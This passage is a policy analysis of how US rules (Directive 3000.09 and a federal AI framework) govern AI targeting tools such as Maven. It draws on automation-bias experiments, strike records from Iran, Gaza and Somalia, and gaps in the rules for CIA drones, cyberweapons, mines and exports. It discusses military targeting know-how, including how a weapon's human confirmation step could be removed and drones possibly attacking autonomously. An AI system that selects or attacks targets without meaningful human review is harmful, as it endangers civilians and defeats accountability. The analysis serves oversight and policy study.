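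The framework was still in force when the bombing of Iran began at the end of February 2026. If staffs relied on AI output as a principal basis for strikes, the Pentagon should already have been following the framework's minimum practices, unless an official had waived them.

Calling Maven a weapon system could have weakened the safeguards during that period, because the deference sentence probably removed AI in weapons from the framework's minimum practices. If the Pentagon had adopted a broad enough definition of "weapon system" in 2025, Maven would have become subject to the directive's rules on interfaces and testing against an adaptive enemy. But the framework's requirements to compare AI with alternatives, counter overreliance and list each high-impact use in an inventory would no longer have applied. That tradeoff has not existed since June 2026, so the CSIS proposal is more attractive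 than it would have been a year earlier.

### One building under both documents

Suppose that in November 2025, when both documents were in force, a US headquarters was fighting an armed group that built rockets in a town. The headquarters used targeting software that drew on informants' reports, intercepted calls and video from unarmed drones.

The software nominated a two-story building as a rocket workshop and ranked it third among forty possible targets. The directive did not apply to the software, because it was not a weapon system, or to the drones, because the directive excludes unarmed platforms. Under the framework, the nomination was high-impact if the staff put the building on the target list mainly because the software recommended it, and the twelve minimum practices then applied. If the software had picked the building because it classified the owner as a member of the armed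 group, the use would also have been presumed high-impact under the threat-classification entry.

If the staff had time to examine only ten of the forty targets, the software's ranking in effect determined which thirty they would ignore. The general test could cover that too, but the headquarters might have argued that the software was only sorting a list.

Next, the software counted people in two weeks of video. It estimated that five civilians lived next door and that the workshop was empty between two and four in the morning. These estimates were used to forecast civilian harm before a strike, so the framework's clause on such forecasts applied. The headquarters needed a rigorously tested tool and trained people who were responsible for the estimate, and no official could waive either condition. The directive still did not apply. It mentions excessive collateral damage in its definition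 of an unintended engagement, but it sets no standard for software that predicts the damage.

The software then suggested a small satellite-guided bomb. Neither document had a specific rule on matching munitions to targets. The framework's general test covered the suggestion if the officer relied on it. The clause on civilian harm probably applied again, because a larger bomb would have endangered more of the people next door.

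The directive covered the bomb itself. The bomb was meant to hit only a target that an operator had selected, so it fitted the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. A laser-guided munition could have been exempt, because the directive excludes manually guided munitions and gives laser-guided ones as an example.

Both documents applied when an officer approved a strike at three in the morning after looking at the screen for two minutes. For high-impact uses, the framework required "appropriate human consideration and/or oversight" and clear accountability. The directive requires anyone who authorizes the use of a semi-autonomous weapon to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

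The directive governed the officer's use of the bomb but not the advice on the screen. Suppose the label "rocket workshop" rested on a single photograph taken in the spring, and the screen did not show this. The directive's requirement for a clear interface would not have helped, because it applies to the weapon's interface. The framework required the agency to assess the quality of the system's data as far as practicable, but did not require it to show the officer the age of each photograph.

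Once the aircraft released the bomb, the directive governed any AI guiding it. If the software later compared images of the building and recommended a second strike, the framework's general test applied to that recommendation.

### Rules that apply with or without AI

The law of war would have applied to every decision in this example even if neither document had existed. The officer had to have good grounds to believe that the building was a military objective, take feasible precautions to protect the neighbors, and call off the strike if the expected harm to them was excessive. Under the law of war, commanders are judged on the information available to them at the time. A wrong recommendation from software does not automatically make an attack unlawful, but it does not excuse a commander who had reason to doubt it.

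Under principles that the United States helped draft in UN talks in 2019, people cannot delegate responsibility for obeying the law of war to machines, according to the Lieber Institute. A Pentagon official told NOTUS in 2026 that operators and their superiors, not the software, are accountable for whether forces use AI lawfully. The official also repeated the common mistake that Directive 3000.09 always requires an operator in the loop.

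Rules of engagement are orders about when, where and against whom troops may use force. They can be stricter than the law and more specific than either policy document. A commander could, for example, forbid attacks on any building that only software had identified as a target, or require a general's approval for any strike forecast to kill more than a certain number of civilians. But commanders can relax the rules during a campaign, and outsiders seldom see them.

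The military also has procedures for choosing targets. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes a 230-page manual on how to identify and approve targets correctly, which warns that carelessness in developing targets can have serious strategic consequences. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* recounts that Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved a separate plan in 2022 to reduce the risk of unnecessary civilian casualties. Neither the manual nor the plan depends on whether a person or a program first suggested the target.

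US policy requires lawyers to review new weapons, but Meier observed that systems such as TITAN, Prometheus and FIRESTORM would never get that review. The United States does not accept that international law obliges it to review new methods of warfare as well as new weapons. Lawyers may advise on each strike that Maven recommends, but no weapons rule requires them to review Maven before the military starts using it.

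### The revised targeting doctrine of 2026

Joint doctrine is the armed forces' shared guidance on conducting operations. Commanders are expected to follow it unless exceptional circumstances require otherwise. For planned targets, it sets out a six-step cycle, which DiNapoli summarizes from a 2013 edition. The commander sets objectives. The staff then develop targets and analyze which capabilities could affect them. The commander decides, forces carry out the attack, and analysts assess the results. AI can speed up target development and capability analysis without changing who makes the decision.

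In June 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had quietly approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine in April that gives AI a larger role. The Pentagon has not published the text, so what is publicly known comes from Bloomberg's account of internal documents. Amoussou (2026) summarizes that account in a news article, *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*. According to the article, current procedures assume that a person initiates each action, but the new edition envisages systems in which AI could start some steps while a person supervises.

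The new edition almost certainly exists, because a representative of the Joint Chiefs of Staff discussed it with Bloomberg. The representative said the revision took several years and reflected lessons from operations and advances in AI. A Defense Department official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously, and that military leaders still make the decisions on using force.

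The extent of the change is less certain. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026), a post on a software company's blog, quotes the doctrine as describing "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and concludes that people will now monitor strikes that AI initiates. The quoted words do not establish this, because an "action" could be as minor as sending a surveillance drone to look again at a building. The post also quotes a warning in the doctrine against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", which would make little sense if the doctrine had done away with human decisions.

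Admiral Bradley, who leads US special operations forces, can see a future in which AI determines what to hit, but only if people are confident that it will "deliver violence only where we intend", according to SecurityWeek. The Pentagon already relies on human approval as a safeguard, but witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that this might not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

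The doctrine cannot override the directive, which comes from a higher authority. If AI started a search for targets and an officer still chose which to attack, the directive would impose no new requirements. But if the software sent a rocket launcher an order that took effect unless an officer objected within thirty seconds, the officer would no longer be selecting the target. The launcher and software together would then work like an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. Using them to attack, and not just to defend, would require the senior review, provided the Pentagon's lawyers treated the two as a single weapon system.

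## How much human judgment remains when AI proposes the targets?

The Pentagon relies on a person's approval to keep targeting software such as Maven under control. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, reject the "flawed presumption" that software preserves human judgment if it shapes a decision to use force but does not carry it out. Whether they are right depends on how people treat a machine's advice. Reviewers may rely on it too much, which is the automation bias that the framework told agencies to counter. They may also reject it despite good evidence that it is better than their own judgment, which is called algorithm aversion.

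### Patriot and Aegis

Air defense crews have worked with machine advice for decades. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita 2024), a study from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the Army's Patriot system with the Navy's Aegis. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and offer similar settings. The crew can identify each radar track by hand or let the system do it. The system can then pick out threats for a person to engage, or fire by itself while a person stands ready to stop it.

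The Army and the Navy used these similar machines very differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics said the training relied on "rote drills". The Navy involved several qualified sailors in identifying a track. A 1991 Navy training manual warned them that the equipment for recognizing friendly aircraft might be faulty.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot missile system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In one, friendly forces mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system. In the other two, Patriot misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified track.

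The Pentagon describes much the same arrangement for Maven. In 2003, a person's approval didn't prevent the Patriot mistake. Overtrust was one of several causes. In a 2005 review of Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed a series of human and machine failures, including unsuitable displays, software and operating procedures.

In the Navy's worst accident, by contrast, the crew made the mistake. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack that weekend.

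The death toll was about a hundred times that of the Patriot errors, but that difference has more to do with the size of the aircraft than with which habit was more dangerous. A handful of accidents is too few to show whether the Army's or the Navy's approach was safer. The comparison is better evidence that orders and training determine how much judgment an operator exercises, even when the machines are nearly the same.

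### What experiments show

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this question in a military setting. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and only seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The experimenters randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it was well tested or still in training, and whether its advice was right.

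People changed their answer 23 percent of the time. In rounds with AI advice, those least familiar with AI changed their answer 19 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 29 percent among people with moderate familiarity and fell to 22 percent among the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, while greater knowledge makes them more discerning.

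Some of the advice was correct, so these rates measure how much it influenced people, not how often it misled them. Participants also had good reason to doubt themselves, since on average they got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing. A trained analyst should have better grounds for questioning the machine's advice.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the original sample who had also attended university and were no older than 25. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the advice against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 percent. When only trials with wrong AI advice were counted, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent after adjusting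 for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, while the civilians barely distinguished between the two. Military education may explain this difference, but the experiment can't prove it, because fewer than half of the invited cadets took part and the civilians had answered three years earlier, before chatbots became common. The cadets also were not experienced targeting officers working through a night shift.

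The paper's finding that cadets and civilians both rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials seems less reliable. That rate would indicate strong algorithm aversion, but the number of trials used to calculate it almost exactly matches the number of all easier rounds with AI advice. The total therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer, so there was nothing to change.

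*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much more deference. Participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile. The robot said that it could make mistakes, and its advice was random.

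The experimenters reminded participants that errors could kill children. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases in the first experiment (135 participants) and 67.3 percent in the second (423 participants). Their accuracy in these disagreements fell from 72.1 percent to 53.8 percent in the first experiment and from 65.0 percent to 41.3 percent in the second, below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

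Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task did not resemble real military procedure. Their results probably differ from the cadets' partly because the cadets could compare the aircraft's wings and tail with a guide, while the robot's partners had only a fading memory of a symbol. Looking longer at the image could not help them remember it.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, came closer to real targeting. The researchers built a replica of a military targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than software, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed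 information closed the gap. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

This is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically approve whatever a computer suggests. It does not show that they catch the computer's mistakes, because someone can trust software less than a colleague and still miss its errors. The added detail made people more willing to approve recommendations, but that is an improvement only if the detail helps them tell good recommendations from bad ones.

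Showing reviewers an AI's assumptions doesn't always make their judgments more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of AI agents on civilian tasks. With the usual long display of the agent's steps, people missed small but important errors. With a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

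### What happens when the number of targets grows

Participants in the aircraft and drone experiments made ten or twelve decisions each, while a targeting staff may face hundreds in a day. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on reviewing AI output where mistakes are costly, expresses the limit as a simple inequality:

V × L ≤ C

The time needed to review every item properly is the number of items multiplied by the time each review takes. If reviewers have less time than that in total, they must either skip some items or check them less carefully.

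In this invented example, four reviewers work an eight-hour shift, which gives them 1,920 minutes in total. If the software nominates 80 targets, they have 24 minutes for each. If it nominates 800, they have 2.4 minutes. If 10 percent of the nominations are wrong and the reviewers catch half of the errors, four wrong targets pass in the first case and 40 in the second. The last two rows of the table change one assumption each.

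| Invented case | Minutes per nomination | Wrong nominations | Errors caught | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 nominations | 24 | 8 | Half | 4 |
| 800 nominations | 2.4 | 80 | Half | 40 |
| 800 nominations, hurried reviewers catch less | 2.4 | 80 | One fifth | 64 |
| 800 nominations, only 1 percent wrong | 2.4 | 8 | Half | 4 |

The second row optimistically assumes that reviewers catch the same share of errors in a tenth of the time. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that reviewers under time pressure become more lenient and less reliable, which makes the third row more realistic, though its figure of one fifth is also invented. The fourth row shows that the software's error rate would have to fall by a factor of ten to keep the number of wrong targets at four. Alternatively, the headquarters could keep the full 24 minutes by finding 40 reviewers instead of four.

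In each of the first two rows, about one in nineteen approved targets is wrong. A defender of the faster process could cite this equal proportion, and it matters if the war requires 800 strikes anyway. But approving more targets at the same error rate means more wrongly chosen buildings and more harm to the people living in them.

Commanders may not notice the problem, because they see only the errors that reviewers catch. They learn of four errors in the first row and 40 in the second, so the reviewers could easily seem to have become ten times more vigilant.

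### Evidence from actual strikes

Most published figures on Maven concern speed and staffing. Besides the comparison between 20 people and 2,000, Kahn and colleagues report in their West Point paper that Army units using Maven cut the time for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. In the Iran war, Maven reportedly brought senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. No error rate appears to be public for the targets that Maven helped to select in Iran.

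The scale of Maven's use in the Iran war is clearer. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces had struck 13,000 targets by the end of the first month. Brian Hudson's commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), citing Reuters, counts 13,500 US strikes and says Maven supported almost all of them. "Supported" could mean as little as displaying the target on a map.

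The first day's 1,000 targets average one every 86 seconds, but many people worked at once, so this doesn't mean that anyone approved a strike in 86 seconds. Former officials told O'Connor that the software largely did what its makers had programmed it to do and that the people behind it may be unable to keep up, though this is informed opinion rather than a measured finding.

Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran. But it does not seem to be publicly established whether software proposed the school as a target, and old data or a person's misjudgment could have led to the same strike.

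More is known about Maven's role in the 2019 US special forces raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, recounts that while most American surveillance focused on the compound, Maven detected a vehicle about 300 meters away that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat. He later told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm laborers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

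Maven apparently detected the vehicle correctly. The commander had to judge who was in it and what they intended, which even perfect vehicle recognition would not have settled. A high score for recognizing objects is therefore weak evidence of how many attacks will hit the right people.

Shabibi also looked at Somalia, where US forces introduced Maven in December 2017. Civilian harm increased, and Shabibi found no evidence that Maven had reduced it. This does not show that Maven caused the increase. It is still secret which strikes used Maven, so outsiders can't separate its effect from changes in the number of strikes or the rules for approving them.

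### The dispute over Israel's software

The best-known allegations about human approval come from Israel's war in Gaza and concern the Gospel and Lavender, a program that reportedly identifies suspected militants. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians* summarizes an investigation by +972 Magazine, which reported that the army used an AI-driven list to select more than 30,000 targets with minimal human input. Personnel allegedly ignored a 10 percent false positive rate and bombed suspected militants in their homes. If both figures were right and nobody corrected the errors, about 3,000 people would have been listed by mistake.

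The Israeli military replied that targets must meet the relevant definitions under international law. According to an article in the legal journal *JUSTICE*, it is a basic principle of the Israeli military that only a commander can make the final decision to use force. The article also lists automation bias as a notable challenge. Mimran, a legal expert who has taken part in Israeli deliberations on targets, told SIGNAL Media that the Gospel is a decision-support tool whose recommendations commanders may disregard. Mimran said a team of experts weighs the intelligence, risks, military benefit and legality of each attack.

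These accounts could both be true, because Israel's reply describes what the rules require, while the allegations concern what people did, especially early in the war. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that targeting procedures are believed to differ between sectors and commanders, so one unit could have checked carefully while another did not.

Kahn and colleagues, relying on later reporting by the *Washington Post*, think the early claim that Lavender's operators had only seconds to decide was probably wrong. They think the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. That would clear some of the reviewers of carelessness, but it would not show that the process protected civilians. If a commander accepts a 10 percent error rate, a reviewer can follow the procedure perfectly and still approve many of the mistaken targets.

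### Can AI reduce civilian harm?

People also make terrible mistakes without AI, or by ignoring correct information from a machine, as the crew of the Vincennes did. Software doesn't get tired and can compare a new image with thousands of older ones, so it might detect a playground that an exhausted analyst overlooks. Even Holbrook and colleagues, whose results are the most alarming, accept that AI could save lives where it outperforms people.

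Horowitz and Kahn found some experimental support for this. Among participants with little confidence in their own skill, those who knew more about AI used its advice better. About half of the changes made by those who knew least corrected a mistake, and the other half introduced one. Among those who knew most, nearly 70 percent of the changes were corrections.

Better evidence comes from a courtroom task. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who check debt-collection cases in which the debtor has not responded. With its help, reviewers were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 24 to 34 percent less time. They made 62 percent fewer errors on one question about the balance owed. The assistant's citations let reviewers look up the evidence themselves.

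The debt-case result shows that AI can make review both faster and more accurate when the evidence is at hand. But a targeting officer rarely has evidence as convenient as a court file. Targets can move, hide or try to deceive the officer, and a mistaken strike cannot be corrected later as a court judgment can.

Whether civilians benefit also depends on how a military uses the time it saves. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes the hopeful version, in which people spend that time on questions such as compliance with the law of war. If software halves the work on each target, a staff can check each one twice as thoroughly or approve twice as many. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that militaries mainly use these systems to generate as many high-value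 targets as possible.

Shereshevsky thinks having AI propose targets could weaken restraint even if every target is lawful and correctly identified. The law of war permits attacks on military targets but does not require them, and armies have often held back, partly because they could not find or strike everything. Shereshevsky imagines a human process that finds a hundred targets in a year and an AI system that finds fifty in a day. Each extra strike may be legal, but together they could cause far more destruction than the human process.

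Among other remedies, Shereshevsky proposes presuming that an AI-assisted strike is illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed number. Shereshevsky also admits that nobody knows whether armies fighting a bitter urban war would destroy much less without the software. This argument is theoretical, unlike the Israeli experiment, but it identifies a decision that checking targets one by one can miss. Reviewers may check whether each building is a lawful target without anyone asking whether the campaign needs to strike another 500.

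The case for AI is therefore plausible and has support from civilian work, but public evidence from war does not yet confirm it. A convincing test would compare the errors made by people alone, software alone, and people using software on past strikes whose results are known. The Pentagon may have run such a test in secret.

### When approval is more than a formality

A reviewer first needs information independent of the software's conclusion. Holbrook's participants could look at the final image for as long as they liked, but this helped little because the image no longer contained the answer. Similarly, an officer who spends 20 minutes with a "weapons store" label and the photograph it was based on can check the software's interpretation of the photograph, but not whether the building has since become a clinic. A recent drone pass or a call to someone who knows the street could reveal that.

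The reviewer also needs to see what the software left out. War on the Rocks (2026), an online defense magazine, distinguishes between a commander who gives too much weight to the option a machine recommends and one who never learns that there were others. Training against automation bias may help the first commander, but the second could be skeptical of everything on the screen and still miss a better option because the software didn't show it.

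Once reviewers have something to check, they need enough time to check it. The research does not support any particular minimum review time, and the 24 minutes in the example above are invented. A headquarters could find its own limit by mixing known errors into practice nominations and measuring how many its reviewers catch as the pace increases. It could then cap nominations at what the staff can handle. Reviewers may be justified in deciding faster about a rocket launcher that is about to fire, but not about a warehouse that will still be there tomorrow.

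Training seems to help, judging by the cadets and the criticism of Patriot's rote drills, but it has to include practice without the machine. After Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, some investigators and analysts worried that automation had eroded the pilots' ability to fly by hand in an emergency. Targeting analysts who only approve a computer's identifications might similarly lose their skill.

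Holbrook and colleagues also suggest making people deliberate before they see the AI's advice, which reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. This may not be enough by itself, since their participants gave a first answer before hearing the robot's, and most still deferred to it when it disagreed.

Finally, reviewers need the authority to refuse a nomination, and doing so has to be a routine part of the job. An officer should be able to stop a nomination because the evidence is thin, without having to prove the software wrong, and silence should never count as approval. War on the Rocks argues that doctrine and command climate determine whether an institution treats judgment as an obligation or as friction. Kahn and colleagues warn that standard procedures could tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, in which case senior officers would be at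 fault, not the operator.

Mimran says Israeli commanders have the right to disregard a recommendation, but such a right is meaningful only if people use it. In the hypothetical shift with 800 nominations, each of the four reviewers handles 200, of which about 20 are wrong. If a reviewer approves all 200, the approval was a formality, whatever the procedure required.

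## Which uses of force did neither document govern?

Some uses of force fell partly or wholly outside both documents. Several of these gaps arose because the framework deferred to Directive 3000.09 on AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The directive does not bind every agency that might use such a weapon, and it excludes some weapons.

The size of these gaps depends on how one reads the sentence. If it removed all weapons AI from the high-impact tier, a weapon that the directive excludes was subject to neither the minimum practices nor the senior review. If it removed only the AI that the directive covers, the minimum practices still applied to other weapons AI. The second reading fits the framework's scope section better, but no official seems to have publicly endorsed it, and an agency that wanted fewer rules could have relied on the sentence's plain wording.

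### The CIA and other agencies outside the Pentagon

Paragraph 1.1.a limits the directive to the Defense Department, so the directive does not bind the CIA, which has long used armed drones. CIVIC (2022), an organization that works to protect civilians in war, included the CIA's covert lethal strikes in its report on American drones. Human Rights Watch noted in 2023 that no policy on autonomous weapons covered the whole government.

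Suppose that in 2025 a CIA drone fired a missile at a truck its operator had chosen, and AI in the missile's seeker kept the missile aimed at the truck. The missile was a semi-autonomous weapon, so the framework left the rules for its AI to the directive. But the directive gives CIA officers no duties. If the missile had chosen its own targets, the CIA would also have had no way to request a senior review, because only parts of the Pentagon submit weapons for one.

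The framework may have required other agencies to follow the directive's policies even though the directive itself did not bind them, because it placed weapons AI under "the policies articulated in" the directive. The CIA could have applied the rules on testing and human judgment fairly easily. It would have had to create its own version of the senior review, since the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs has no authority over the agency.

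Some of the framework probably applied to the CIA's weapons anyway. If the prohibitions still covered weapons, the agency could not have used a poorly tested program to forecast casualties before a strike. Department heads could also add categories to the high-impact list for their own components, so intelligence community leaders could have added one that covered these weapons.

Covert action has its own statute, which requires the president to approve each operation in a written finding and report it to the congressional intelligence committees. A finding may not authorize anything that violates the Constitution or a federal statute, but the provision does not mention international law. When a UN investigator criticized the CIA's drone attacks in Pakistan in 2010, a CIA spokeswoman replied that the agency's operations were "designed from the very start to be lawful" and subject to close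 oversight within the government, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Overseers can examine whether a strike is justified, but no public rule requires anyone to check how the missile's software performs.

The gap extended beyond intelligence agencies. The framework also bound the Department of Homeland Security when it used AI in a national security system, a term that includes equipment integral to weapons. The framework could therefore have covered an armed robot with AI at a border crossing, but it would have deferred to Directive 3000.09, which does not bind border agents.

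### Cyberattacks

The directive covers non-kinetic force in general but excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". It therefore applies to a device that stalls a truck's engine with radio waves, but not to code that stalls the same engine through a computer network.

Stuxnet, a computer worm that came to light in 2010, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. It spread between computers, looked for a particular arrangement of industrial controllers, and sabotaged the machines attached to them without an operator approving each attack. News reports attributed it to the United States and Israel. A similar worm today would fall outside the directive. It would probably have fallen outside the framework too, because Stuxnet followed fixed instructions and did not use what most people would call AI.

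The framework did cover some cyber weapons that used AI. Its list of high-impact activities included malicious software designed to let AI act "automatically and without human oversight", but the rest of the entry is ambiguous. It may have covered only software in which AI wrote or rewrote code in a way that risked malfunction, spread or damage. Or any one of three abilities may have been enough: rewriting code, spreading autonomously, or damaging or disrupting critical infrastructure.

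An AI agent might black out a city by logging in to a power company with a stolen password and using the company's own controls. On the narrower reading, the entry would not have applied, because the agent would not have rewritten any code. On either reading, a headquarters could have argued that a person was watching the agent work, so the entry did not apply.

The framework's general "principal basis" test could have covered many of these cases, since a blackout endangers hospital patients and an AI's choice of target may be the main reason for the attack. The framework therefore left a much smaller gap than the directive did. However, the framework's clause on casualty estimates probably did not cover a forecast of how many patients the blackout would kill.

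Federal law requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defense committees within 48 hours of certain sensitive military cyber operations, and to report the results of legal reviews of cyber weapons. The law of war also applies to cyberattacks in an armed conflict. None of these rules specifies how closely a person must supervise software that chooses its own targets.

### Mines and unarmed platforms

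The directive excludes mines without defining them or explaining why. Mines seem much like autonomous weapons, since they attack whatever sets them off and no operator selects the victim.

The lack of a definition matters for more sophisticated mines. The US Navy's CAPTOR, a Cold War weapon, was a capsule on the seabed that released a homing torpedo when it detected a submarine. A modern equivalent might use AI to distinguish a warship from a ferry. The directive's senior review and its limits on time and area would apply if this weapon counted as a torpedo launcher, but not if it counted as a mine, even though a mine can wait for months. The framework would have governed the AI in such a mine only if the deference sentence left weapons the directive excludes under the minimum practices.

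Treaties regulate some mines in more detail than the directive regulates any weapon, but they cover land mines more fully than sea mines. The United States is a party to a 1996 protocol that requires precautions to protect civilians from land mines, records of minefields, and self-destruct mechanisms in antipersonnel mines scattered from a distance. The protocol does not cover anti-ship mines at sea, and a 1907 convention on sea mines deals with much older technology.

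The directive also excludes unarmed platforms, such as the surveillance drone Scharre gives as an example. Such a drone can still be essential to an attack, for instance by following a truck and sending its position to a missile battery. In that case, the directive covers the missile but not how the drone determines that this is the same truck it detected an hour earlier.

The framework had no exclusion comparable to the directive's. It covered the drone's AI if the use was high-impact, just as it covered software that proposed targets from a command post. High-impact uses of the drone's AI fell outside both documents only after the White House rescinded the framework.

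Armed drones began in this category. Human Rights Watch recalls criticism that early models escaped proper review because the military first deployed them unarmed, for surveillance. The 2023 version of the directive makes this harder by requiring a senior review before an existing system is turned into an autonomous weapon, unless an exemption applies. A surveillance drone fitted with a missile would still avoid that review if its operator chose the targets, because it would be semi-autonomous.

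### Research before formal development

The Pentagon's Michael Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the directive "does not, does not, cover S&T". S&T, or science and technology, is the stage of laboratory work, early prototypes and field experiments. Breaking Defense noted that even the most advanced autonomous programs, including the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft and the Navy's uncrewed ship Sea Hunter, were then still at that stage.

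Horowitz's statement was broader than the directive's text. The directive applies to the "design, development, acquisition, testing, fielding, and employment" of weapons, and it directs the military services to develop "experimentation strategies" that support human judgment. Early research is clearly exempt only from the senior review, which starts at formal development.

The framework had its own exclusion for basic and applied research, which applied unless the purpose was to develop a particular AI application within the agency. The framework would not have governed a university team's Pentagon-funded study of how neural networks recognize vehicles. An Army laboratory that trained a network to recognize tanks for a new munition would not have qualified for this exclusion. But because the framework deferred to the directive, the laboratory's work would probably have fallen under the directive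 instead, and the senior review would still have been years away.

This gap seems less serious than the others because most experiments do not involve attacks on anyone. The directive also defines fielding to include any operational use, even of a prototype, so a service could not avoid the second approval by sending an experimental autonomous weapon to war and calling it a demonstration.

By the time the three senior officials see a design, engineers may have spent years developing a munition with no radio link to an operator. The officials can still reject it, but a redesign at that point would be expensive.

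### Semi-autonomous weapons that software could change

Semi-autonomous weapons must meet the directive's other rules but are exempt from the senior review, and the framework's minimum practices probably did not apply to their AI. The category includes many ordinary homing missiles, for which a senior review would add little. It also includes weapons that could choose their own targets if someone changed the software.

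Some weapons can already operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone", according to Just Security. A drone might find a vehicle, send its picture to an operator, and wait for the operator to press "confirm". Removing that confirmation step could be a very small change, because the drone's software already recognizes vehicles and steers toward them.

Paragraph 2.12.c of the directive requires combatant commanders to prevent that change unless senior officials have approved it. But the exemption depends on what the Pentagon *intends* the weapon to do, so before the change, no senior official has to ask how accurately the drone would choose targets by itself or how easily a unit could remove the confirmation step. The directive requires "appropriate" protection against tampering, but it does not specifically require a lock on an unused autonomous function.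 A unit whose radio links keep failing under enemy jamming would have a strong reason to remove the confirmation step.

Outsiders might never find out whether a drone attacked autonomously. A 2021 UN report described how the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, was used in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to its operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously. The manufacturer disputes this and says that an operator carries out the drone's precision strikes. Examining the hardware would not settle the question, because the same drone could attack either way.

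Testing after an update is the main safeguard. The Pentagon's operational test office directs much of that work, and the 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). According to a defense of the directive in War on the Rocks, several of its requirements only spell out what weapons developers should already be doing. That is a fair point about testing, but the senior review adds a judgment by officials outside the service that wants the weapon, and semi-autonomous weapons never go through that review.

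### Weapons and targets for allies

Under paragraph 1.2.e of the directive, a single sentence on exports, the Pentagon approves sales and transfers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons through its existing procedures for protecting technology and disclosing secrets to foreign governments. Those procedures mainly concern whether a buyer should have the technology. The directive does not require the buyer to train its operators to any standard or to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment. As Human Rights Watch notes, the United States loses exclusive control over these weapons once they leave the country.

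The directive's wording on senior review may leave another gap. It requires both approvals for a weapon that the Pentagon will develop "and then" field. An autonomous munition that the Pentagon developed only for export would apparently need the approval before development but not the one before fielding, which checks whether tests and training have shown that people can exercise judgment.

Neither document mentions giving target information to another country's military, which is simpler than selling it a weapon. For example, American software might identify a house as a militia headquarters, and US analysts then send its coordinates to an allied air force, which bombs it. The directive does not apply to this strike because the software is not a weapon and the bomb is not American.

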